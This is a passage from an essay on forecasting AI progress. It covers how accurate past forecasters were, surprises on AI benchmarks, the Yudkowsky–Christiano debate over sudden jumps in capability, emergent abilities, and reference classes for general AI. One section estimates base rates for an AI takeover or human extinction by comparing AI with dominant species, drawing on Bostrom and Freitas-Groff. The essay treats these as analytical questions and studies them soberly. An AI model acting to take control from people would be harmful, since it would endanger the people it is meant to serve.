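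This is severe overconfidence, although the test has weaknesses. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were so vague that the judges disagreed about them. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries.

These forecasters expected too much, which is the opposite of Rutherford's mistake. But the mistakes a list can reveal depend largely on what kind of predictions it contains. A list of things experts expected by a certain date can show only that some came late or never, while a list of things they dismissed can show only that some happened after all. Neither can show whether experts are usually too optimistic or too pessimistic.

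A broader collection of forecasts gives a better idea of what affects accuracy. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods or used quantitative methods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts that got the date wrong were about as likely to be too early as too late.

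Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, and higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects. Their result isn't directly comparable to Albright's 45%, because the forecasts and the scoring were different. But it shows that long-range forecasts can be useful, at least when the forecasters know the field.

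### Recent forecasts about AI

Forecasters have recently underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by large margins. In 2021 the best AI system solved 6.9% of MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the median forecast on a prediction platform for 2025 was 52%. Jacob Steinhardt, the researcher who had commissioned the forecasts, was surprised that they were so high.

The same forecasters had expected a score of about 13% by June 2022. The actual score was 50% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*), already close to their forecast for 2025. By 2025 the best systems scored above 97% on a 500-problem version of the test. The forecasters' stated range for 2025 was only about 40% to 60%, but the platform made it hard to enter a wider one, so they may have been less confident than they appeared.

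MATH was one of four benchmarks in that exercise. Progress was slower than forecasters had expected on another, which tests whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberate attempts to fool them. More recently, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) concluded from benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

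These forecasts are better evidence than the stories about Rutherford and Fermi, because the forecasters gave numbers in advance and someone checked them. They support raising short-range benchmark forecasts. They are weaker evidence about general AI, since a system can do very well on competition problems and still be unable to do most jobs. Some older AI forecasts were also far too optimistic, such as Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, which took forty.

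Forecasts about general AI are also sensitive to wording. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers in which the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A second group was asked about machines taking over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, and their combined answers reached 50% only after 121 years. Yudkowsky thinks the researchers had no way of making such estimates. A commenter suggested that the second group gave later dates because they had just been asked about a series of individual jobs, each harder to automate than the last. Either explanation is a reason to put little weight on the exact number of years.

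Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes without breaking any. The other said that no system would reach 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems were then scoring 50% to 60%. Within months one had reached about 70%, which was closer to the range the expert had ruled out but still below it. Yudkowsky's question is a useful check on anyone who is sure that general AI is decades away, because that person should find it easy to answer.

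### Surprise without a jump

A *surprise* is the gap between what a forecaster expected and what happened, so it doesn't require a jump above the past trend. The MATH scores were about three years ahead of the forecasts, but MATH was only about a year old in June 2022, so there was hardly any past trend for the scores to jump above. If the forecasters had expected 50% by 2022, the same scores would not have surprised them.

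Wilbur Wright's surprise isn't evidence of a jump either. He and Orville had been testing gliders since 1900, and they built their powered aeroplane of 1903 on what they learned. Most of the world knew little about this work, so the flight seemed more sudden to everyone else than to the brothers.

The George Washington Bridge was a jump that didn't surprise anyone who had followed the project. Nuclear weapons were both a surprise and a jump, but the evidence for the jump is the long record of explosive power. Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" adds nothing to that evidence, because the jump would have been just as large if he had predicted the bomb.

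## Whether general AI could arrive as a single discovery

The record temperature for superconductors depends on one substance, so a single good sample can put it a century ahead of its trend. Some people think general AI could arrive in much the same way. Their argument is roughly this:

- General intelligence is one thing, perhaps a single algorithm, that somebody can find.
- Until somebody finds it, AI systems lack it, whatever else they can do.
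- Finding it brings a large gain in ability at once.
- So AI may jump far above its past trend, as superconductors did with the copper oxides.

Progress would jump whether someone found the algorithm after decades of looking for it or while working on something else, so the argument doesn't depend on the discovery being accidental.

Yudkowsky debated the idea in a series of online discussions in 2021. He thought AI could go abruptly from limited usefulness to overwhelming power. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected progress to be very fast but mostly continuous. Carl Shulman, another researcher, largely agreed with Christiano. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* is a transcript of his part in the debate.

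People on both sides often call such a discovery the "secret sauce". *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki article, points out that the phrase covers several disagreements, including whether AI needs a few big insights or many small ones, and whether intelligence is simple to describe. An answer to one doesn't necessarily settle the others. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was a simple and important idea that brought no large gain at first. It takes only a page or two to explain, and researchers popularised it in 1986, but a neural network didn't win the main image-recognition contest until 2012, when researchers had faster chips and many more labelled pictures.

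### Is general intelligence one thing?

AI Impacts lists three reasons for thinking that intelligence might be simple. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly. The kinds of thinking needed for the board game Go might be enough for a large class of other problems. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, may be the right algorithm and need only more hardware, in which case the discovery has already been made.

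AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps are rare. The argument works only if intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and very simple inventions cause jumps more often than they seem to. However, AI Impacts doesn't count simple inventions separately, so its reply depends on a general impression of how often they cause jumps.

The main evidence for a single discovery comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor roughly seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Yudkowsky argued that evolution adds genes slowly, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have been enough for farming, metallurgy and nuclear physics. No early human needed nuclear physics to survive, so that ability must have come with a more general one.

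Christiano and AI Impacts both answered that natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, not the things humans are now so good at. By that standard, early humans may not have been far ahead of other apes. Engineers, by contrast, try to make AI useful, so they should build moderately useful systems along the way. AI Impacts also suspects that humans owe much of their success to sharing ideas through language, rather than to much better individual brains.

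Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. He argued that a small change in design brought a wide range of abilities, whatever natural selection favoured, so designs like that exist. This is a good reason to think a jump is possible, but it doesn't show that AI developers will skip the less capable designs, which they can sell.

Shulman suggested that primates may have become clever through better hardware rather than a new algorithm. He cited research by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, which found that brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents, but only to the power of roughly 1.1 in primates. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore makes a rodent's brain about 40 times as heavy, but a primate's only about 13 times as heavy. An elephant's cortex weighs about twice as much as a human's but has only a third as many neurons.

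On this account, the nearest equivalent in AI is making neural networks larger, which developers can do gradually. Shulman leaned towards this view but admitted the evidence was inconclusive. In one study the genetic correlation between brain volume and cognitive performance was only 0.24, so most of the genetic differences in human ability must come from something else.

Yudkowsky had said that some of the important changes came long before humans, somewhere between the dinosaurs and the primates. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who also took part, asked why the invention of neural networks or backpropagation shouldn't then count as AI's equivalent. In that case, the key discovery would be decades old, and researchers would have been improving on it ever since.

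### New ideas usually start out worse

The first example of anything raises some measure from zero. The first roller coaster, for example, raised the amount of joy that roller coasters had caused. AI Impacts uses "starting high" for the more interesting case of a technology that is already impressive on some measure when it first appears. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had previously built smaller ones that could carry a person.

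AI Impacts expects few important measures to behave like this. If a new ability matters, it should also improve some broader measure that people were already tracking, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The distance people could fly in an aeroplane rose from zero in 1903, but aeroplanes didn't affect the speed of crossing the Atlantic until 1919.

Christiano made a similar claim about new ideas in general, saying that they usually begin worse than what they replace and need a lot of work to catch up. His examples were solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning. A forecaster can then track the progress of both the old and new technologies, and usually has plenty of data before the new one overtakes the old. In important fields, investors also tend to notice the new technology before that happens.

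Christiano accepted that jumps happen, but he expected them mostly in fields where few people work, and expected them to become rarer as a field attracts more money. In November 2021 Yudkowsky offered a possible counterexample, a program called EfficientZero that had learned Atari games from about two hours of play. By one outside estimate, it needed about a quarter as much experience as its predecessor. Christiano replied that few people had worked on learning Atari games that quickly, and that he thought the two previous years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold gains. He said a large commercial application from a clever idea in a little-studied area would be much stronger evidence against him.

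This makes his view testable in principle, but the result depends on what counts as a field. As one commenter pointed out, a start-up may succeed where large companies failed. Its idea would count as coming from a neglected field under a narrow definition, but from a crowded one under a broad definition.

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* describes the disagreement as one about whether progress will come from existing systems improving along their present curves or from developers switching to new systems that improve much more steeply. Another commenter suggested that new ideas more often change the rate of progress than cause a jump. Even changes in rate may be uncommon. Chip designers needed a long series of new ideas to keep shrinking transistors, and many of them only kept the old trend going.

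### Yudkowsky's answer about thresholds

Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful technology nearly always has weaker predecessors, but denied that they must produce a weaker version of the same effect. The Wright brothers' earlier machines included gliders and kites, but no powered aeroplane that flew 80% slower. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

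A nuclear reactor shows how a small change in design can have a huge effect. Suppose each neutron produces an average of *k* neutrons in the next generation. Starting from one neutron, the expected number after 10,000 generations is *k* to the power 10,000. If *k* is 0.999, this is about 0.00005, so the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.001, it is about 22,000 and still growing. Yudkowsky expected a similar effect from AI systems that can improve AI.

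This convincingly answers the argument that similar designs must have similar effects. However, the reactor also shows that people can sometimes predict a threshold. As Fermi's team built the first reactor in 1942, they measured the neutrons after adding each layer and worked out roughly which layer would start the reaction. They could do this because they knew what to measure, whereas AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of *k*.

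It is also hard to say whether present systems lack general intelligence or have a poor version of it. In the 2021 discussions Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky, described the missing ability as reasoning about messy physical environments. A commenter asked whether the language model GPT-3, the game-playing system MuZero or a Tesla driving itself did this badly rather than not at all. Bensinger said that MuZero and the Tesla did not count as doing it, and that he could see a case for GPT-3 but didn't accept it. Without a test chosen in advance, a supporter of the argument can keep saying that the real discovery is still to come.

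Shulman said he would take Yudkowsky's view much more seriously if a new discovery, rather than more computing power, caused a sudden break from the trend in automated programming or in solving problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. The break would have to be much larger than the one from the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. Yudkowsky agreed that such breaks were much more likely on his view, but he didn't predict any within the next three years.

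### Would the gain come all at once?

Even if one missing ability held AI back, its discovery might bring only a modest gain. AI Impacts considers several reasons to expect more.

One argument for a sudden jump is that AI systems have uneven skills. A self-driving car has to match a human driver in every necessary skill before it can replace one, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. When such cars become common, bicycle safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of machine or worker replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use some of a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with satellite navigation, though other strengths, such as a computer's fast reactions, are hard to lend to a human driver.

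Another reason to expect a jump is that software is easy to copy. Once a company has trained one general AI, it could run many copies. AI Impacts thinks this would amplify a jump but not create one. A new audio player also spreads to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying would matter more if the first general AI were much better than the systems already running, but that difference is the jump that copying is meant to explain.

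A third argument is that a small technical improvement can be worth a lot if it crosses a threshold. AI Impacts answers with an example. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first gun to reach it would be much better but also much more expensive, so speed would jump but there would be little or no jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern.

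But manufacturers can spend money to reach a threshold only if they know it exists. If nobody knows which idea AI lacks, investors can't bid up the cost of finding it. Yudkowsky also doubted that investors are as far-sighted as this argument requires. His example was Evergrande, a Chinese property company. He had read about its troubles several weeks before its shares fell sharply in 2021, even though far more people trade shares than build AI.

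### Three unplanned findings

Machine learning has had its own surprises, and three of them show what an unexpected discovery in AI can look like.

The clearest accident is *grokking*, which OpenAI researchers found while training small neural networks on arithmetic. According to MIT Technology Review, they had left some networks running for days instead of hours. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes one network that had learned nearly all its practice examples within 1,000 training steps but could not solve new ones. Researchers would normally have concluded that it had only memorised the answers. After close to a million steps, it solved almost all the new examples too.

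In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a similar network and found that it had been gradually building a general method while its score on new examples stayed low. Researchers gained some insight into how networks learn from grokking, but it didn't noticeably speed up AI progress. It also isn't a discontinuity in Grace's sense. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes her as saying that she usually means one system doing much better than a previous one, not a sudden change while a single system is training.

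*Few-shot learning* was less of an accident. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Given a few examples of two-digit addition, it got nearly all the sums right, while a version about a thirteenth of the size got only about half right.

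GPT-3 surprised most people outside the field, who had not expected one text predictor to do so many things. OpenAI had built it partly to find out whether this ability would grow with size, and earlier work on *scaling laws*, the regular relationship between a model's size and its prediction errors, had forecast its overall performance. That performance stayed close to the trend, although several abilities improved suddenly. Cotra pointed out in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that Christiano had expected GPT-3 to work, and Yudkowsky accepted that it was noticeable evidence for Christiano's view.

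Chain-of-thought prompting means showing a model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried this with Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems, and its score rose from 18% to 57% with no extra training. It was surprising that such a simple change helped so much, and that it helped only very large models.

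The previous record on these problems was 55%, set by a system that other researchers had trained specially for them. So the method raised this model's score by 39 points but the record by only two, which fits Christiano's claim that new ideas start out no better than the alternatives. More than two years later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by trial and error to produce long chains of reasoning. The idea probably contributed to faster progress after that, but only with much more work and computing power.

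### Do abilities appear suddenly in larger models?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collects dozens of examples, including GPT-3's arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance and then rose steeply.

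Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring causes much of the apparent jump in models' abilities. If a model earns a mark only when all ten digits of an answer are right, and it gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, its chance of earning the mark is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
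|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the left-hand column improves gradually, the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which gave credit only if the whole answer matched. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, most of the suddenness disappeared.

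The sudden rise still matters. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit answer gets little benefit from a model that gets seven digits right, and a car that handles 99% of road situations still needs a driver. However, a forecaster who tracked the chance of getting each digit right could have anticipated the rise.

Later work suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run either learned a general method or didn't. The share of successful runs changed gradually as the models grew, but anyone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. AI companies usually train their largest models only once, so they could easily see such jumps.

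Predicting particular abilities is still difficult. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

These examples only weakly support the single-discovery argument, because the abilities came from making a known design larger. They show that gradual improvement can have sudden results, but they aren't evidence that progress in AI depends on a missing algorithm. A jump between two sizes of model also isn't necessarily a jump over time, since developers may release several models of intermediate size.

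### What the measurements show

The longest record is in chess, where the rating of the best program rose fairly steadily for decades. AI Impacts found one jump, in 2007, worth just over five years of earlier progress. It calls this a discontinuity, although in its study of 38 trends it counted only jumps worth more than ten years of progress.

In image recognition, the best-known advance is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, then to 15.3% with AlexNet. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, that last drop would have taken a little over four years, so AlexNet came about three years ahead of the trend. Two points are too few to establish a reliable trend, though, and AlexNet changed what researchers worked on much more than this figure suggests.

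Go may be the closest example of a ten-year jump in progress. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. By 2017 DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so Go was 11 years ahead of schedule. Part of the gain came from more hardware, and games between versions of the same program can exaggerate differences, so Christiano put the jump at about ten years. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had chosen the measure afterwards to make progress look smoother, but Christiano said the graph he used dated from 2014.

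Even AlphaGo's gain in playing strength came from several versions of the program over about two years, not from a single advance. DeepMind had also spent far more on Go than anyone before it. Shulman used the earlier trend in Go programs and AlphaGo's first results to bet correctly that AlphaGo would beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

A discovery that gave AI general intelligence should improve scores on almost everything, so a good place to look for one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The rate of progress changed some months before OpenAI released o1, so training models to reason can't easily account for all of the change. The pace has been steady since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August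 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts OpenAI's newest flagship at 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year.

A ten-year discontinuity is a demanding standard for a field that moves this fast. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, about 41 points below GPT-6 Astra. At the pre-2024 pace of about 8 points a year, 41 points would take a little over five years. So if OpenAI had released Astra the day after GPT-4, the jump would have been about half the size needed. The absence of a ten-year jump therefore doesn't show that AI has had no changes large enough to matter.

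### A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The most dramatic recent gains are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles in which a system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the best AI score at 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. The Foundation's later reports put Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

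Whether Astra's result was a discontinuity depends on how far ahead of the earlier pace it came. Between March and July the record rose by nearly 30 points, or 7.4 points a month. At that pace, Astra's further 32.5 points would have taken 4.4 months, but they took about six weeks, so the result came roughly three months early. Even a perfect score the day after Claude Opus 5's result would have been only about nine months early. No model could have produced a ten-year jump from there, because the scale stops at 100%.

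The gain between March and July is harder to judge because no trend came before it. A trend created by testing older models would mean very little, because it would depend almost entirely on how long AI systems had been scoring close to zero. If a model from 2020 scored zero, for example, the record would have risen by 0.5 points in about six years, and Claude Opus 5 would have been more than 350 years ahead of that trend. Adding even older models would make that figure larger.

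The software that connects a model to the test, called a harness, also affects the score. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats models from different companies alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. This 37-point difference is larger than the gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the Standard harness.

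Two companies made large gains on ARC-AGI-3 within six weeks of each other, so the gains probably did not depend on a discovery that only one of them had made. Christiano would also expect rapid progress on a new test, because few people have had time to work on it. A sudden jump in the Epoch index would be much better evidence for a single discovery, because the index covers many kinds of task. The index rises 15 points a year, so a model that scored 30 points above the previous best would be about two years early.

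## Which reference class fits general AI

General AI would be an invention and the result of an ambitious research programme. It might also be a technology as widely useful as electricity, or the first thing on Earth able to outthink people. Each description puts it in a different group of past cases, and those groups have very different track records. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *reference class problem*.

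### One case in many classes

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, and an Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so the statistics alone don't settle whether he should go.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, later suggested using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Venn's patient, this means English people with tuberculosis who have moved to Madeira, if there are enough of them. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the rule doesn't help when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap.

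Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss an example of this in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten have paid. Ten of the thousand are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he paid is 1% judging by the whole crowd, 90% judging by the Scouts and 67% judging by the Canadians.

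These numbers imply that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid, so somebody must be in both groups, and only Alfred is. If twenty people had paid, the numbers wouldn't settle whether he did. Still, it's worth checking what the details of a case imply before arguing about its class.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that redefining "probability" doesn't avoid the problem. People who define it as a frequency need a class to count. Those who define it as a personal degree of belief can choose any consistent set of numbers, but if they want past cases to guide their beliefs, they have to decide which cases. Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion. The chance that Alfred paid *given that he is a Scout* is well defined, and so is the chance given that he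 is a Canadian, but there may be no further fact about his chance of having paid.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when a forecaster makes many predictions. Suppose two hospital models give the same average risk but disagree about 500 patients, with one predicting that 20% of them will return within twelve weeks and the other 40%. The hospital can treat those 500 patients as a new class and count how many return. If 39% do, the first model is wrong about them and can be corrected.

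The first arrival of general AI is a single event, so forecasters can't test reference classes for its date against repeated outcomes. They could still compare how well different classes predict smaller developments, such as how quickly businesses adopt new AI products. A class that predicted these well would deserve more weight, though it could still mislead forecasters about general AI.

### Electricity, farming and apes

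In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one that people can use in almost every part of the economy. They expect this "normal" technology to change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) used the history of factories to explain the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric generator and gained little. The large gains came when they gave up the central source of power and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, with new training and new labour laws. This took forty years. He expects AI to follow the same course, and thinks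 organisations have hardly begun to rebuild themselves around the technology, even in software engineering.

Present AI fits this class fairly well. Narayanan's team tested models from about two years of releases and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson in May 2026, said that AI could not yet do even one 2022 job from start to finish.

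The forum essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects don't show that AI belongs with past technologies, because something quite different might also have gradual effects at first. This is a fair logical point, and there is also a specific reason to doubt that the forty years would apply to general AI. People had to redesign the factories and train the workers because an electric motor couldn't. General AI could do much of that work itself, although it would still have to wait for new buildings, new laws and its customers' consent.

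The economist Robin Hanson uses a much smaller reference class, past changes in the growth rate of the world economy. By his rough estimates, the hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 230,000 years, the farming economy about every 900, and the industrial economy about every 15. Farming made growth roughly 250 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. If AI sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

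Hanson's class contains two changes in the growth rate, or three if we include the appearance of humans, and the estimates for the distant past are very uncertain. But the class shows that growth has sped up enormously before, which a forecaster who looked only at the last two centuries would miss.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares general AI to a new species. Humans became dominant through intelligence rather than strength, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas themselves. He thinks our fate could depend on AI in the same way.

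In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tries to quantify this comparison. About half of the world's megafauna (very large animal species) went extinct after humans arrived. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows, the other seven have never driven another species to extinction. The average for a great ape is therefore 50% divided by eight, or about 6%. Across the roughly 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%.

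So even someone who has settled on the class "intelligent species" can get 50%, 6% or 0.1% from the same extinctions. In support of the lower figures, Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to them. The 50% figure makes more sense for someone who thinks that reaching human-level intelligence was the important change, and that merely being smarter than other animals matters little.

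| Reference class | Who uses it for AI | Number of cases | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals | Davidson | About ten, all successes | An 8% chance of general AI by 2036, after several adjustments |
| Ordinary technologies | Sempere | 50 | About a 0.1% chance a year of a large jump |
| General-purpose technologies | Narayanan and Kapoor | A handful | Decades between the invention and its main economic effects |
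| Changes in the growth rate | Hanson | Two or three | An economy that doubles within weeks or months |
| A more capable species | Bostrom, Freitas-Groff | One, eight or 450 | Anything from almost no extinctions to half of the largest species |

These reference classes conflict less than they seem to, because most of them concern different questions. Only Davidson's is about when general AI will arrive. The forty years that factories took to reorganise came after electric power was invented, so they don't help predict that date. The megafauna figures apply only once the more capable species exists. A person could consistently believe that general AI is unlikely before 2036 and that it would be very dangerous whenever it came.

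Narayanan and Hanson disagree about how fast the economy would change after general AI arrived. Narayanan thinks it would take decades, and Hanson thinks it would take months.

### The argument over the outside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length in 2008 about which reference class fits general AI. Hanson thought that nobody had a tested theory of how a self-improving AI would behave, so he preferred ideas that had already worked on many other cases, such as what economists know about innovation and growth. A new theory made for one unprecedented event can sound convincing, but nobody has had a chance to find its errors.

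Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well on problems like planning a school textbook. There are many past projects, they take too long for similar reasons, and a new project differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. He thought AI was different because human brains stayed much the same from farming to industry, whereas an AI that rewrites itself would change the intelligence doing the inventing. In such cases, he thought people should reason about causes and settle for rough conclusions, such as "fast" or "slow", because the details would be too hard to predict.

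He later complained that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end conversations. One person says AI is like past technologies, another says it is like the arrival of humans, and each rejects the other's reference class. He calls this *reference class tennis*. Neither has a rule for choosing a class, so they are left with the disagreement about AI they started with.

Freitas-Groff has two replies. First, a base rate should be a starting point for discussion, which people can then adjust for what they know about the case. Second, people can learn from arguments over reference classes, because some classes are more plausible than others and a list of them shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. In his own list, someone who relies mainly on what humans did to other animals would estimate a much higher risk.

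I find his second reply more useful than his first, but a list can show what someone would have to believe without showing whether to believe it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the wider dispute as one between worldviews, each of which seems obviously true to the people who hold it. People with different worldviews will also disagree about which reference classes are plausible.

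Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, made a different complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He argued that people had stretched the phrase far beyond counting similar cases, to include extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a known bias, and distrusting claims that sound strange. Forecasting research supports some of these methods well, but using one name for all of them makes the others seem well supported too. Kokotajlo suggested dropping the phrase and naming the method.

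His advice helps with AI forecasts. Extending METR's time horizons and comparing AI with electricity can both be called "the outside view". But the first assumes that a recent trend in AI will continue, and the second assumes that AI resembles electricity, so they can fail for quite different reasons.

### How averaging can decide the answer

A forecaster who can't choose a class might average several. Then the result can depend almost entirely on the kind of average.

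Freitas-Groff collected many estimates of the share of the world's resources that a newly dominant species controls within fifty years. He adjusted the timescale because an AI might act much faster than an animal species. The estimates range from less than one part in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, about 425 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%. These figures are shares of resources, not probabilities that AI takes over or that humans die out.

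For the geometric mean, he turns each percentage into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the root. An example shows why this mean is so much lower. Humans use about half of the Earth's land. Dividing that half among the eight species of great apes gives 6.25% each, and dividing it among 450 species of primates gives 0.11% each.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
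|---|---|---|
| 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| The same three, and one in ten billion | 14.1% | 0.03% |

Adding one tiny estimate lowers the arithmetic mean by a quarter and the geometric mean by more than 99%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest estimate.

The geometric mean can be a good way to combine forecasts from several people, because someone who gives odds of a million to one may know something the others don't. But the tiny figures here come largely from choices about what to measure and what to divide by, so it seems wrong to treat them as the confident opinion of a well-informed person.

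The arithmetic mean also has a more direct justification here. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four estimates in the table a one in four chance of being the right guide. The expected share is then 14.1%, a quarter of their sum. The 50% estimate contributes 12.5 percentage points however small the others are. This also shows the arithmetic mean's weakness, since anyone can raise it by adding one high estimate to the list.

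The choice of average hardly matters when the estimates are close together. For the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction, Freitas-Groff gets 3.9% with one average and 2.8% with the other. How the inventions are grouped matters more. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, and his rule for *n* cases without an extinction gives a chance of 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven broad categories of threatening invention would give about 6%, while eighty separate inventions would give about 0.6%.

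Across his reference classes, his estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. He describes the work as rough and invites readers to change the weights. The averages are useful mainly alongside the full range, because an average alone hides how much the classes differ.

### From 10% to 30%

Sempere used a simpler method to reach an estimate for AI. He had concluded from his 50 technologies that about 10% have a large robust jump at some point, and that for those the chance of one is about 1% per year. For AI he raised the first figure to about 30% and the second to 2%. He said he was not doing this in a principled way but drawing on his experience as a forecaster.

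The first change, from 10% to 30%, raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7. By Bayes' rule, that requires a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, so whatever Sempere knew about AI would have to be nearly four times as likely for a technology that jumps as for one that doesn't. Together, the two changes raise the chance of a large jump within ten years from about 1% to about 5.5%.

The only specific evidence Sempere mentioned was that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity for language models. A commenter replied that GPT-3 had only continued a known trend. Sempere answered that OpenAI had spent more money, and sooner, than he had expected. Unexpected spending is not necessarily a discontinuity.

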